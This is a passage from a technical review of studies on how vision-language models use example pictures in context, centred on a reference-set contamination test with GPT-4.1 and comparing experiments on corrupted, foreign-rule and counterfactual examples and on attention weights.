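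A gap of 8.5 points would clearly show that a vision-language model learns a spurious association from its prompt. The references would have changed the answer for about one in nine of the poisoned negatives that GPT-4.1 would otherwise have got right. Cohen's convention is also a strange guide here, because by the same measure the benefit of correct references is negligible too. The rise from 65.91% to 69.46% has an $h$ of about 0.08, slightly smaller than that of the contamination gap. De Santis and colleagues call the rise a measurable improvement and the contamination gap tiny, but the main difference between the two results is that the rise was measured on 7,325 pictures and the gap on 293.

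The experiment would need about 1,200 poisoned negatives, and proportionally more standard negatives, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3.4-point gap. Running it with four different choices of B for each attribute would give 1,172 poisoned negatives. The pipeline costs $0.14 per concept for about 40 calls. At the same price per call, the original 293 poisoned negatives cost about $1, and the larger set would cost about $4.

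The z-test also treats the pictures as independent, but pictures in the same batch share an attribute, and some attributes are much harder than others. Comparing each poisoned negative with the standard negatives from its own batch would remove some of this variation in difficulty and probably narrow the interval a little.

### Two kinds of negatives, one kind of reference set

De Santis and colleagues did not test the poisoned negatives with clean references, so the effect of contamination could be larger or smaller than the 3.4-point gap.

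The effect of contamination would be smaller if GPT-4.1 already tends to report A in pictures with B. For example, if A is "brown back" and B is "brown wings", the poisoned negatives are birds with brown wings whose backs, according to CUB, are not brown. Many people would hesitate over such a bird, and GPT-4.1 might well call the back brown even with perfect references. If pairs like this raised the clean false positive rate on poisoned negatives to 23%, contamination would have had no effect.

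The effect would be larger if the poisoned negatives were unusually easy to classify. In the main pipeline, half of the negatives in each concept's labelling set are chosen because they resemble the positives. De Santis and colleagues changed nothing else in the pipeline for this test, so its standard negatives may have included such lookalikes, while a poisoned negative only had to show B. If so, GPT-4.1's false positive rate on the poisoned negatives might have been only 17% with clean references, and contamination would have added 6 percentage points.

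Running the same batches with clean references would settle this. GPT-4.1's answers can vary between identical runs, so the experimenters should run the clean version twice to see how many answers change by chance. If 15% of the answers on the 1,172 poisoned negatives changed between clean and contaminated references, the margin of error for the effect would be about 2 percentage points either way. These runs would cost less than $15 in total at the pipeline's prices.

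Standard negatives that show B are probably a smaller problem. If B appears in a tenth of them and contamination raises the error rate on every picture with B, the gap shrinks by only a tenth. The experimenters could use CUB's labels to remove these pictures and exclude very common attributes without collecting new answers.

The published results cover only negatives. With five wrong references, GPT-4.1 has fewer correct pictures to learn from, so it might also miss more birds that do have a rufous crown. This would be a harm from contamination, though not a spurious association. Comparing the rates of correct "present" answers under the two reference sets would show whether it occurs.

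### Errors in the human labels

All these rates treat CUB's labels as the truth, but De Santis and colleagues warn that the labels are noisy enough to limit the accuracy any labeller could reach. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared each picture's labels with the majority labels for the bird's species, using a common selection of 112 attributes. The two agreed for about 82% of picture-attribute pairs. When they kept only the labels that crowdworkers had marked as definite, a little over half of the total, agreement rose only to 84%.

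Not all of the remaining 18% is error, because males and females of a species can look different and a bird's legs may be hidden in the grass. Saralajew and colleagues also found clear mistakes, such as a picture with labels for the bird's body and tail when only its head is visible. Agreement was particularly low for attributes that are hard to see, such as details of the tail.

Wrong labels for B weaken the test. If a fifth of them are wrong, then on average one of the five contaminating references and one in five of the poisoned negatives don't show B. GPT-4.1 can't mistake a striped wing for a rufous crown in a picture with no striped wing, so a true effect of 5 points would appear as 4 points at most.

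Labels for A can also be wrong. If a bird has a rufous crown but the crowdworker missed it, GPT-4.1's correct answer counts as a false positive. This probably accounts for part of the 20% base rate. It also hides some of the effect, because contamination can't change an answer to "present" if it is already "present". If some of the 20 supposedly correct references don't show A, the real contamination rate was higher than 20%, and even a "clean" set of 25 would contain errors.

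Several people who know birds could correct the labels by checking the 293 poisoned negatives and the 1,465 contaminating references for both attributes. That is fewer than 1,800 pictures, and the experimenters could then use the new labels to reanalyse the original answers without calling GPT-4.1 again. Using the majority label for each species, as *Concept Bottleneck Models* does to reduce noise, wouldn't solve the problem, because it can list a striped tail for a picture in which the tail is out of view.

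### An average over 293 unrelated pairs

Each attribute had one randomly chosen B and one poisoned negative, so the result is an average over 293 very different pairs. The effect could be strong in a few of them even though the average is small. In the earlier example, a complete switch from A to "A or B" raised the false positive rate by about 40 points. If GPT-4.1 made that switch for one pair in twelve and ignored the contamination in all the others, the average gap would be close to the observed 3.4 points. At the upper end of the confidence interval, the same calculation gives about one pair in five.

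An extra error or two for every concept would be a nuisance, but a classifier in which one concept in twelve stood for something other than its label would repeatedly give wrong explanations for some classes. The experiment can't distinguish between these two possibilities because it has only one poisoned negative for each pair.

A random B may also be easier for the model to reject than real contamination. Most random pairs of attributes have little to do with each other, like a hooked bill and a spotted belly. A unit in a classifier is more likely to mix features that look alike or often occur together, such as red and rufous bellies. The names of such features give the model less reason to exclude the wrong pictures.

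To check for this, an experimenter could choose 30 pairs, half closely related and half not, and collect 40 poisoned negatives for each. The total would again be 1,200, but the results would show whether the errors concentrate in certain pairs. A full switch to "A or B" would be noticeable even within a single pair, because it would produce around 24 false positives out of 40 instead of eight.

### One contamination rate and one model

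The test only tried five wrong references out of 25. In practice, a badly chosen set could easily contain ten, and the experiments with text suggest that more wrong examples do more harm. Running the same pictures with zero, one, two, five and ten wrong references would show where GPT-4.1 starts to change its answers, if it does at all. A false positive rate that climbs steadily with the number of wrong references would be much stronger evidence of an effect than a single gap of 3 or 4 points.

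De Santis and colleagues ran the contamination test only on GPT-4.1, but they repeated the main pipeline with InternVL3.5, a large open model, in place of GPT-4.1. With the classifier limited to about five concepts per prediction, accuracy fell from 73.70% to 71.40% on the birds and from 72.18% to 56.76% on ImageNet. They noticed that InternVL3.5 gave the units more generic names, and many were so similar that the pipeline merged them, leaving 195 bird concepts instead of 278.

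They didn't contaminate its reference sets, which is a pity, because generic names should make contamination more dangerous. A model has reason to reject a picture of a striped wing as an example of "rufous crown", but not as an example of "patterned plumage". Newer models could be less affected than GPT-4.1 if they are better at noticing that a picture doesn't fit the name, or more affected if they learn more from example pictures, including the wrong ones. Models have also seen a great deal of text and many photographs of birds, so they probably have a firm idea of what a crown or a wing is before they see any references. The results might differ with unfamiliar images and technical names.

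### What the name contributed

The claim that GPT-4.1 mainly follows the concept's name is an inference from the small gap. No experiment gave a model the references without the name. With the name and no references, GPT-4.1 reached 65.91% accuracy, so it can do most of the task from the name alone. That result doesn't show that the name protected it from the five wrong pictures, because GPT-4.1 might have made little use of the reference grid.

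Another appendix of the paper describes a test close to the missing version. To find out how much their classifier's accuracy depends on the meaning of its concepts, De Santis and colleagues replaced every concept name with "bird" followed by a random dictionary word, and had GPT-4.1 label pictures for concepts such as "bird pizza". They removed the reference grids for this test because the pictures in them could have revealed the original concept.

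So they evidently thought GPT-4.1 might work out a concept from 25 pictures even when the name was meaningless. This fits their view that GPT-4.1 ignored the contamination because the concept had a meaningful name. But they took this step as a precaution and didn't measure what would have happened with the grids in place.

An experimenter could run the missing version by putting the grids back. GPT-4.1 would see 25 birds with rufous crowns under the name "bird pizza" and then label a new batch, which would test whether it can learn the concept from the pictures alone. The experimenter would then replace five of the 25 birds with birds that have striped wings, and compare how much this changes the labels for new striped-winged birds when the concept is called "bird pizza" and when it is called "rufous crown".

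The word "pizza" already has a meaning, so GPT-4.1 might answer "absent" whenever a photograph contains no pizza. An invented word would avoid this problem. Another test could use the same contaminated references with partly informative names, such as "crown colour" or "head feature". If the name stops GPT-4.1 from counting striped wings as the feature, the false positive rate on striped wings should rise as the name becomes vaguer.

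## Experiments that corrupt, replace or select the examples

The bird test didn't measure how much the concept's name reduced the effect of the wrong pictures on GPT-4.1. Shabtay and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B an instruction without a hint, which is close to removing the name, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 44.8%. When they also gave it examples of a different rule, it did worse than with no examples. So wrong example pictures can have a large effect on a vision-language model, at least when all of them are wrong and no text contradicts them.

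### An instruction without a hint

Each instruction came with one, two or four demonstrations. The specific instruction was to give something like the mathematical result of a blue number and a red number. It didn't name the operation, so the model still had to learn that from the demonstrations. The generic instruction was only to look at the demonstrations and answer the final query.

The two accuracy figures are averages over two tasks. In Operator Induction, the model has to work out an arithmetic operation from the examples. In Clock, only the example pictures convey the rule.

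| Examples | Clock, specific instruction | Clock, generic | Operator Induction, specific instruction | Operator Induction, generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.3% | 9.3% | 77.3% | 62.0% |
| 2 | 69.7% | 11.7% | 82.3% | 76.7% |
| 4 | 85.3% | 17.3% | 98.7% | 91.3% |

Most of the fall comes from Clock. Going from one example to four raised accuracy on Clock by 29 points with the specific instruction, but by only 8 with the generic one. The hint therefore seems to have helped the model see what to look for in the examples rather than just replacing them, much as the name "rufous crown" directs attention to a bird's head. On Operator Induction, the model could learn from the pictures without a hint, and its accuracy rose by 29 points between one example and four.

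Over a wider set of 11 tasks, the generic instruction lowered average accuracy by only 7.5 points, from 69.8% to 62.3%. On a task about shapes, it raised accuracy from 81.0% to 95.8%. How much a model depends on the text evidently varies a lot between tasks, so a contamination test might also give quite different results for different kinds of concept.

### Examples of the wrong rule

Shabtay and colleagues altered the examples in four ways on five tasks, always using the generic instruction. They shuffled the answers, so that a picture could be paired with another picture's answer. They shuffled the pictures and left the answers in place, which also breaks up the pairs. They replaced all the examples with examples of a different, "foreign" rule. For instance, the examples might show two numbers being multiplied when the right rule is to add them. Finally, they removed the examples.

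The table gives the untrained model's losses in percentage points, and the accuracy that remained.

| Examples | Loss, 2 examples | Accuracy | Loss, 4 examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | – | 57.5% | – | 66.6% |
| Answers shuffled | 19.3 | 38.2% | 30.9 | 35.7% |
| Images shuffled | 19.8 | 37.7% | 30.5 | 36.1% |
| Foreign rule | 43.5 | 14.0% | 50.2 | 16.4% |
| No examples | 25.3 | 32.2% | 34.2 | 32.4% |

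A model that ignored its examples would score about 32%. With foreign-rule examples, the model scored only half that, so the examples must have pushed it towards wrong answers. General confusion is a poor explanation, because shuffled examples are confusing too, yet accuracy with them was slightly higher than with no examples. The harm came from examples that consistently followed the wrong rule, and the simplest explanation is that the model worked out that rule and applied it.

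The model could also fail just by copying the format of the foreign examples. Shuffled examples keep the right kind of answer, but foreign ones may not, for instance if their answers are colours and the query needs a number. Accuracy alone can't show whether this is happening, so a test would have to count how many of the model's wrong answers are the ones the foreign rule would give.

Shuffling the answers also lowered performance by much more than the 0 to 5 points that Min and colleagues typically found for random labels in text, probably because the instruction was generic and the model could infer the rule only from the answers.

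None of this contradicts the bird test, in which De Santis and colleagues named the concept and replaced only a fifth of the references.

| | A fifth of the examples wrong | All examples wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text gives the concept or rule | Bird test: false positives 3.4 points higher on poisoned negatives, not significant | Untested |
| Text gives no hint | Untested | Foreign rule: 16 to 18 points less accurate than with no examples |

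When a prompt has no hint and only foreign examples, the model isn't wrong to follow the foreign rule, so the large losses don't show that it would depart from a concept it had been told. The experiments also differ in that Qwen3-VL-8B is a small model and was given two or four examples, each with its own answer, while GPT-4.1 was given 25 pictures that shared one name.

The most useful missing experiment would be to state the rule at test time while still showing foreign examples. The tasks and examples already exist, so only the instruction would have to change. If accuracy stayed high, the stated rule would have protected the model from pictures known to mislead it.

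Work on text suggests the protection might be incomplete. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) repeatedly showed models examples that contradicted an instruction. The models could drift from following the instruction to continuing the pattern. Scores on standard capability tests didn't predict well which models would do this, so a more capable model isn't necessarily safer.

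### Training a model to use its examples

Shabtay and colleagues suspected that models learn little from example pictures because they are trained too little to do so. They built a training set called MIME, with 23,578 synthetic puzzles about subjects such as polygons, coloured grids and simple 3D scenes. Each puzzle has one to five examples, and no text reveals its rule.

Qwen3-VL-8B's average on the five tasks rose from 59.0% to 76.2% after training on MIME, about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 76.1%. Large recent models evidently have trouble with some of these tasks too. On Clock, Claude Opus 5 scored 36.1% and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 31.0%, while Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 12.8% to 62.8% after training.

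To see whether hiding the rule mattered, they trained another copy on the same puzzles with the rule written in the prompt. They tested both copies with the generic instruction.

| Training | Correct examples (2 / 4) | Answers shuffled (2 / 4) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% / 66.6% | 38.2% / 35.7% |
| Rule stated | 69.6% / 78.9% | 43.3% / 36.1% |
| Rule hidden | 74.5% / 88.6% | 38.8% / 36.3% |

The copy that had to find the rule itself learned more from correct examples. Its accuracy also fell more when the answers didn't match their pictures, by 52.3 points with four examples, compared with 42.8 for the other copy. Shabtay and colleagues interpreted this as greater dependence on the examples. However, all three versions had about 36% accuracy with four shuffled examples, so the trained models' larger drops were mostly due to their higher accuracy with correct examples.

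Training with the rule stated but no examples barely helped, with an average of 61.5%. So most of the gain came from practice at learning from examples rather than from practice with the pictures and rules.

A variant called Demonstration Text Attention Dropout (DTAD) randomly hides half of the example answers during training. An example without its answer can help only through its picture. This model scored 90.0% with four correct examples, 30.1% with no examples and 8.5% with four foreign ones. This is probably the strongest evidence that wrong examples mislead because the model learns from them, since the version that used correct examples best also did very badly with foreign ones.

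A model that learns better from pictures could therefore be harmed more by contaminated ones. But MIME never includes pictures that conflict with a stated concept, so a model trained on it gets no practice at deciding whether to trust the concept or the pictures. Adding puzzles that pair a correct name with a few wrong pictures might teach it to discount the pictures.

### Where the model's attention goes

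Shabtay and colleagues also looked inside the models. In each layer, attention weights determine how much the model draws on each part of the prompt when it processes another part. They took the attention that runs from the text of the new question to the examples, and computed how much of it went to pictures:

$$\text{visual share} = \frac{\text{attention to example images}}{\text{attention to example images} + \text{attention to example text}}$$

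In the first 12 of the model's 36 layers, training did not change the visual share. In the next 12, training with a hidden rule raised it by 6 to 9 percentage points. DTAD raised it in the last 12 layers as well, and more consistently across tasks. Training with the rule stated pushed the share below that of the untrained model in the middle and late layers, apparently because the model learned to attend to the written rule.

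In another test they blocked attention to the example text and measured how much of the freed attention moved to the example pictures. With four examples, the share was 24.6% for the untrained model, 26.9% after training with the rule stated, 29.7% with the rule hidden and 31.3% with DTAD. Even after training, most of the freed attention went elsewhere. Blocking the text perhaps makes the prompt closer to a reference set, whose pictures have no answers of their own.

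A model that pays more attention to images doesn't necessarily learn more from them. DTAD raised the visual share of attention in the late layers but left average accuracy over the 11 tasks at 77.4%, the same as with ordinary training on MIME. Two earlier methods that directly shift attention towards the example images, DARA and MGI, left the untrained model's accuracy at 62.3%. A low visual share is therefore weak evidence that a model would be unaffected by bad images.

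### Words that only pictures define

*Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) studied how far models extend a new name, using made-up words so that the pictures were the only source of meaning. The researchers generated pictures of 90 things: 30 familiar ones, 30 hybrids such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, and 30 that resemble nothing real. Even the familiar things got invented names, so a chair became a "blomwich". The researchers then edited each picture in up to 20 steps along 11 dimensions, for example by changing its colour or removing parts, which produced 19,176 images.

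They tested three small open models, Qwen2-VL, Idefics-3 and Molmo-2, as well as GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one test, they showed each model the original picture with its invented name, among four similar-looking pictures with their ordinary names. The model then had to complete a caption for an edited version of the original. All five models used the invented name least often for familiar things and most often for wholly new ones. GPT-4o Mini was especially likely to use ordinary names.

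This supports the idea that examples don't easily override existing meanings. However, a chair with a new name is still a chair, so giving its ordinary name isn't really a mistake. The test measures which word the model tends to use more than it measures what meaning the model assigns to the new word.

The other main test avoided this problem by collecting ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, of whether the original and an edited version could both have the invented name. Thirty people also rated 80 pairs each, giving 2,400 judgments on 800 pairs.

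People and models largely agreed on which edits mattered. Removing or adding parts and deforming the shape lowered the ratings most, while changing the colour had little effect. Across average ratings for 56 combinations of edit and strength, the correlation between human and model ratings ranged from 0.74 for Idefics-3 to 0.92 for GPT-4o Mini, where 1 means both put the combinations in the same order. Within a single kind of edit, the correlation could be much weaker, and for changed backgrounds Gemini's was −0.25.

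A high correlation also doesn't mean that the models draw the line where people do, and they were much too generous. By the tenth step of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating was below 3, or "somewhat disagree", while most models were still between 4 and 6. By the last step, people had come to rate unfamiliar things two points lower than familiar ones, but the models rated both about equally.

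Tür and colleagues checked whether a model would agree to anything by giving Qwen2-VL 1,000 pairs of entirely different objects. Its most common rating was 3, but in 30% of cases it gave a 6, or "agree". In the human study, every participant rejected the unrelated pairs that served as attention checks.

These prompts contain no wrong examples, so they can't show whether contamination widens the meaning of a word. They do show a problem with repeating the bird test using invented names. If a model already extends the word to unrelated objects, its false positive rate will be high even with clean references. Five pictures of striped wings could then raise that rate only a little, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the pictures had no influence. All five models are fairly small or old, and newer ones may extend the word to fewer unrelated objects.

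### Examples that contradict what a model knows

In *From Introspection to Best Practices*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used eight examples with yes/no questions, such as whether there are two cats in the picture, and reversed the answer in every one. As with flipped labels in text, accuracy well below 50% means that a model learned the reversal.

The six open models had between 4 and 80 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. None learned the reversal from randomly chosen examples, and choosing examples whose pictures resembled the test picture didn't help. But when the examples had questions similar to the test question, every open model fell well below 50%. Xu and colleagues suspect that similar questions make the reversal easier to notice because it shows up mainly in the text.

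Copying could produce the same result. Suppose most pictures in the collection that are paired with a question about a blue sky show one. The retrieved examples would then mostly have the reversed answer "no", and a model that copied it would be wrong without having learned to reverse anything. Testing the models on groups of similar questions, each with true answers split evenly between "yes" and "no", would separate copying from a learned reversal.

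GPT-4o kept giving the true answers however Xu and colleagues chose the examples. That looks like the faithfulness to a stated concept that De Santis and colleagues attribute to GPT-4.1. But it may also result from training, since Xu and colleagues think GPT-4o might have recognised the reversal and refused to give false answers. Refusing to give false answers wouldn't necessarily help with a contaminated reference set, because the model may infer from the images that the name covers striped wings and so not recognise its answer as false.

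Even correct examples can cause new errors. In Wang and colleagues' leg-counting task, examples raised the two largest models' accuracy by about 30 points on animals with unusual leg counts but lowered it by 6 or 7 points on ordinary animals. The drop probably occurred because the models don't always count correctly.

Xu and colleagues also changed only the pictures or only the text of the examples. With the 80-billion-parameter model IDEFICS, removing the example pictures or replacing them with random ones made little difference on several tasks, while wrong questions or answers often hurt performance more. The exception was reading labelled fields from documents, where the pictures contain the information the model has to extract. They used a smaller model for that task because the 80-billion-parameter one answered at most three of 200 questions correctly, and the smaller one answered only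 30. On the other tasks, replacing the pictures may have made little difference only because the model wasn't using the original ones.

Xu and colleagues asked models questions that couldn't be answered from the picture, with examples that included such questions and responses like "I don't know". GPT-4o's score rose from 28.2% without examples to as much as 46.6%, and OpenFlamingo-4B's from 12.0% to 85.6%. But all 500 test questions were unanswerable, so a model that refused every question would have scored perfectly. Without answerable questions, the test can't distinguish models that learned when to refuse from models that just refused more often.

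### Choosing examples that break up coincidences

Examples can also mislead a model when all their answers are correct. *Retrieving Counterfactuals Improves Visual In-Context Learning* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a program retrieved the pictures most similar to a photograph of a Magnolia Warbler. Too many of them showed Myrtle Warblers, and the model answered "Myrtle Warbler". Similar pictures tend to share backgrounds, poses and other incidental features as well as the important ones, so they give the model little help in telling which features matter.

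The CIRCLES method adds examples that differ from the new picture in one key feature. The model first lists the features that matter most for the answer, such as breast colour. For each feature, it writes a caption describing the new picture with only that feature changed, and CLIP finds real pictures that match the caption. If a bird with a plain belly but otherwise similar plumage turns out to be a Pine Warbler, the example shows that the belly matters. If the background stays the same while the species changes, the background is a less convincing clue.

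Half of the 32 examples come from this search and half are ordinary nearest neighbours. The table gives accuracy on identifying bird species in CUB.

| Model | No examples | Random examples | Nearest neighbours | CIRCLES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 10.6% | 10.0% | 65.4% | 72.0% |
| Gemma3-12B | 30.3% | 29.3% | 76.4% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 7.1% | 15.8% | 72.3% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.8% | 26.3% | 82.2% | 82.2% |

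Most of the gain comes from using similar pictures at all. The models could get this gain without learning what each species looks like, because a nearest neighbour often has the right label and they can copy it. A model that copies would pick up a mislabelled neighbour's error just as easily. Copying also helps explain why examples matter so much more here than in the bird test, where correct references added only 3.55 points and had no species labels to copy.

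Xiong and colleagues also ran CIRCLES on flower species and on two sets of open-ended questions about pictures. Averaged over all four collections, it beat nearest neighbours by 0.8 to 4.8 points, with the largest gain for the smallest Gemma model. They compared CIRCLES with two other selection methods. MUIER, which also compares the new picture with the text of each candidate's question, did about as well as nearest neighbours. MMICES, which ranks similar pictures by how well they match the question, scored only 14% to 36% on birds, presumably because the question is the same for every bird.

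The advantage of CIRCLES over choosing nearest neighbours grew when there were fewer pictures to choose from. With Gemma3-4B on bird pictures, the relative improvement was 10% with the full collection and 16% after three-quarters of it was removed. This fits the idea that counterfactual examples help most when the neighbours are poor, but the pictures were removed at random and the remaining ones were still correctly labelled.

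It is less clear that the counterfactual pictures themselves help. On birds, Gemma3-4B did as well when Xiong and colleagues gave it only nearest neighbours and a written list of the important features (71.99%) as it did with CIRCLES, which finds pictures to illustrate those features (71.97%). The pictures did help on OK-VQA, one of the sets of open-ended questions, where the model scored 31.3% with them and 26.2% with the written list.

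Xiong and colleagues did not test CIRCLES with contaminated examples, and they report only overall scores, which don't directly show whether the method prevents spurious associations. CIRCLES might help with a contaminated set by adding an image of a bird with striped wings and no rufous crown, marked "absent". But it relies on the model to select the important features, and in one reported failure the model selected a nearby nest as the feature for identifying a bird.

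## Whether models use the example images at all

In the bird test, GPT-4.1 reported the stated concept only slightly more often on poisoned negatives than on standard ones. De Santis and colleagues attribute the small difference to the concept's name, but a model that barely used its example images would give the same result.

If GPT-4.1 resisted the wrong pictures because it recognized that they didn't fit the name, better models should resist them too. If it resisted them because it made little use of the pictures, that resistance could disappear once developers fix this weakness. The small benefit it got from correct references is compatible with both explanations.

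Results differ on whether models use example images, largely because some tasks require the images and others don't. In some experiments, models do just as well when the example images are black, while in others, blank images eliminate everything the model had gained from its examples.

### Examples without their pictures

In *What do vision-language models see in the context?*, dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025) had seven open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters write captions for three collections of photographs. For each photograph, a program retrieved similar pictures with human-written captions to use as examples. The researchers then blacked out the example pictures but kept the captions, or removed the pictures altogether.

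Most models did about as well with black example images as with the originals, and both versions of InstructBLIP improved on two of the three datasets. Removing the images entirely helped the LLaVA models but made the base version of Idefics2 much worse, probably because it had been trained on documents that alternate images and text, and captions alone broke that pattern. For these models, performance sometimes depended on whether the examples included images, but hardly on what those images showed.

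This is weaker evidence that models ignore the example images than it seems, because those images could add little information. The models could already write captions and were given the new photograph. The example captions also described similar scenes, so a model could reuse their wording.

*True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares tasks that require the example pictures with tasks that don't. On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, Qwen2-VL scored 78.6% with no examples, 78.7% with four examples without their pictures, and 79.1% with complete examples. The researchers then built TrueMICL, seven tasks meant to be unsolvable without the example pictures. It includes the clock and arithmetic puzzles that Shabtay and colleagues later used. The table gives average accuracy on TrueMICL.

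| Model | No examples | Four examples without pictures | Four complete examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 36.4% | 41.0% | 77.7% |
| Idefics3 | 26.0% | 29.1% | 42.0% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 23.0% | 27.9% | 44.6% |

The example images raised Qwen2-VL's score by 0.4 points on VQAv2 and by almost 37 points on TrueMICL. A small benefit on one task is therefore poor evidence that a model can't use example images. The benefit also varied within TrueMICL. The images raised Qwen2-VL's accuracy from 38.3% to 96.0% on a task about palindromic numbers, but only from 27.7% to 31.0% on the clock puzzles.

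The bird test probably has more in common with VQAv2. GPT-4.1 could label most of the birds correctly from the concept's name alone, so even a model that reads examples well would gain little from the reference pictures. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o improved considerably on TrueMICL with four examples, so GPT-4.1 probably could learn from pictures too. More plausibly, it neglects reference pictures unless the text leaves something open. Such a model would behave almost exactly like one that is faithful to the stated concept when the name is clear, but it would depend on the pictures, including the wrong ones, when the name is vague.

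### Good and bad examples that make no difference

Early work suggested that models use examples in shallow ways. *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* (2024) found that models given carefully selected examples did no better than a majority vote over the examples' answers, and that they tended to copy the answer from the last example. A model can match a majority vote or copy an answer without using the example images.

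Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking or Reasoning*, tested this by taking examples from a different dataset than the questions. The accuracy of OpenFlamingo, an older model, rose steadily with more examples when they came from the same dataset as the questions, but usually rose little or not at all when they came from another. The answer format explains part of this difference, because the scoring accepted only exact matches and examples from the same dataset showed the model what a valid answer looks like. In one case, OpenFlamingo gave a correct two-word answer and got no credit because the expected answer was one word.

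They then tested newer models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, plus Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On reasoning questions, examples rarely helped much. On M³CoT, a set of multi-step problems, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 70.2% without examples and 70.0% with the best number of them. InternVL2.5-8B-MPO fell from 73.5% to 69.0%.

One part of this study was in effect an accidental contamination test. For models trained to reason step by step, each example included the model's own explanation and answer, some of which were wrong. VL-Rethinker-7B gets about a third of M³CoT questions wrong, so perhaps a third of its examples were wrong. When Huang and colleagues filtered out the wrong ones, its accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +0.5 points, depending on the number of examples.

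The model probably makes little use of the examples, so this result is weak evidence that it resists contamination. Worse examples didn't affect the answers much, but basing the explanations on correct ones written by people didn't help either, with changes between −1.4 and 0 points. The errors were also scattered over different answers, which did less harm in Bodner's text experiments than errors that all pointed the same way.

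Huang and colleagues concluded that current models don't learn from examples as they should. But they chose questions that are well defined without examples, so their results don't rule out the large gains that Chen and colleagues found on tasks that depend on the pictures.

### What attention weights can show

Several of these researchers also measured attention weights, which enter the model's calculations through a weighted sum:

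$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, and $v_j$ is the information available at position $j$. The weights from each position add up to 1. A position can be a piece of text or one of the vectors that represent an image.

In the analysis by dos Santos and colleagues, Idefics2 and the LLaVA models gave most attention to the opening words of the prompt, the new photograph and the instruction. LLaVA-Next-Interleave gave almost none to the example pictures. One version of InstructBLIP concentrated on the example pictures and ignored the captions. But it didn't need the pictures' content, since on two collections its captions were no worse, and even improved, when the pictures were black. Its attention was also much the same with black pictures. A large attention weight $a_{ij}$ is therefore little evidence that a model uses a picture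 if the value vector $v_j$ contains nothing that affects the answer.

Low attention to images doesn't prove that a model ignores them either. In one analysis by Chen and colleagues, image vectors received only 28% of the attention, yet example pictures greatly improved the scores of all three models on TrueMICL. They also tested DARA, a small set of trained multipliers that increase attention to pictures. It raised the share to 46.7% and Qwen2-VL's accuracy on TrueMICL from 77.7% to 83.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples reached 80.2%, so about half of the gain may have come from training on the tasks rather than from the extra attention.

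Information about a picture can also reach the answer indirectly. In the deeper layers, $v_j$ already includes what position $j$ gathered in earlier layers, so a word after a picture can pass on information about it. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) traced how changing a picture altered a model's verdict about safety. Blocking the last position of the prompt, where the answer begins, from attending to any image vectors left at least 92% of the effect. Blocking the text after the picture from attending to them left only 24% to 56%. Someone who measured only the attention from the last position would have wrongly concluded that the picture hardly mattered.

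### Finding a rule but not applying it

Some models may read the example pictures correctly and still fail to use the information in them. Wang and Li (2026), in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, tested this with a puzzle in which one object differs from the others. The examples determine whether shape or colour defines the odd one out. Each puzzle has a picture version and a written version. The table gives accuracy with no examples and with four.

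| Model | Written, none → four | Pictures, none → four |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8% → 88.4% | 45.2% → 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.0% → 80.5% | 43.6% → 76.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49.4% → 91.4% | 44.6% → 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 50.0% → 89.7% | 48.0% → 78.8% |

Pictures were less effective than text in three of the four models, but they still raised accuracy by 18 to 33 points, so the models are unlikely to be ignoring them entirely. The larger model in each family also gained more from pictures than the smaller one.

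To find out what goes wrong, Wang and Li measured attention from each example's answer to different parts of its picture. In the middle layers, this attention focused on the correct odd object, even when the model got the new puzzle wrong. The last position of the prompt paid almost no attention to the examples in those layers. It attended to them only in later layers, where the answers' attention was less focused on the correct object. Wang and Li concluded that models work out the rule in the middle layers but don't reliably apply it to the new puzzle.

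This fits the scores, but the attention evidence has the weakness described above: the rule could reach the last position through other text. Wang and Li tried to fix the problem by copying the attention pattern from the middle layers into the later ones. Accuracy improved by at most 1.1 points across four models and four tasks, so either the fix is too crude or the failure has another cause.

In a more direct test, Wang and Li made attention uniform across the image vectors, so that the model could no longer focus on a particular object. With four examples, Gemma-3-12B's accuracy fell from 72.9% to 50.6%, not far above its 44.6% without examples. They took this as evidence that the model must find the right objects in the examples to benefit from them. But by their description, the change affected image vectors in general, not just those from the examples, and a model that can't focus on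 objects in the new picture will fail even if it used the examples well. Gemma-3-27B dropped to 0%, far below its score without examples, which suggests that the change damaged the model more broadly. A better test would make attention uniform only within the example pictures.

### Examples that correct a habit

The best evidence that models use example pictures comes from Wang and colleagues at Princeton University. Their main test set has 1,160 pictures for five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, judging which way an object faces, and judging where it is relative to another. Of these pictures, 650 are ordinary and 510 are edited to show something unexpected, such as a pink raven or a diamond-shaped stop sign.

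An image generator also produced or redrew the ordinary pictures, so signs of editing didn't distinguish the two kinds. Two people labelled each picture without knowing the intended answer, and the researchers kept it only if both chose that answer and found the picture clear. They kept 510 of 936 edited candidates.

The prompts contained between 0 and 32 examples, with balanced answers and a mix of ordinary and edited pictures wherever possible. The researchers repeated each test with ten different sets of examples. The table shows how accuracy changed when the number of examples increased from 0 to 16.

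| Model | Edited pictures | Ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | +15.1 points | −1.6 points |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | +27.2 points | +2.9 points |

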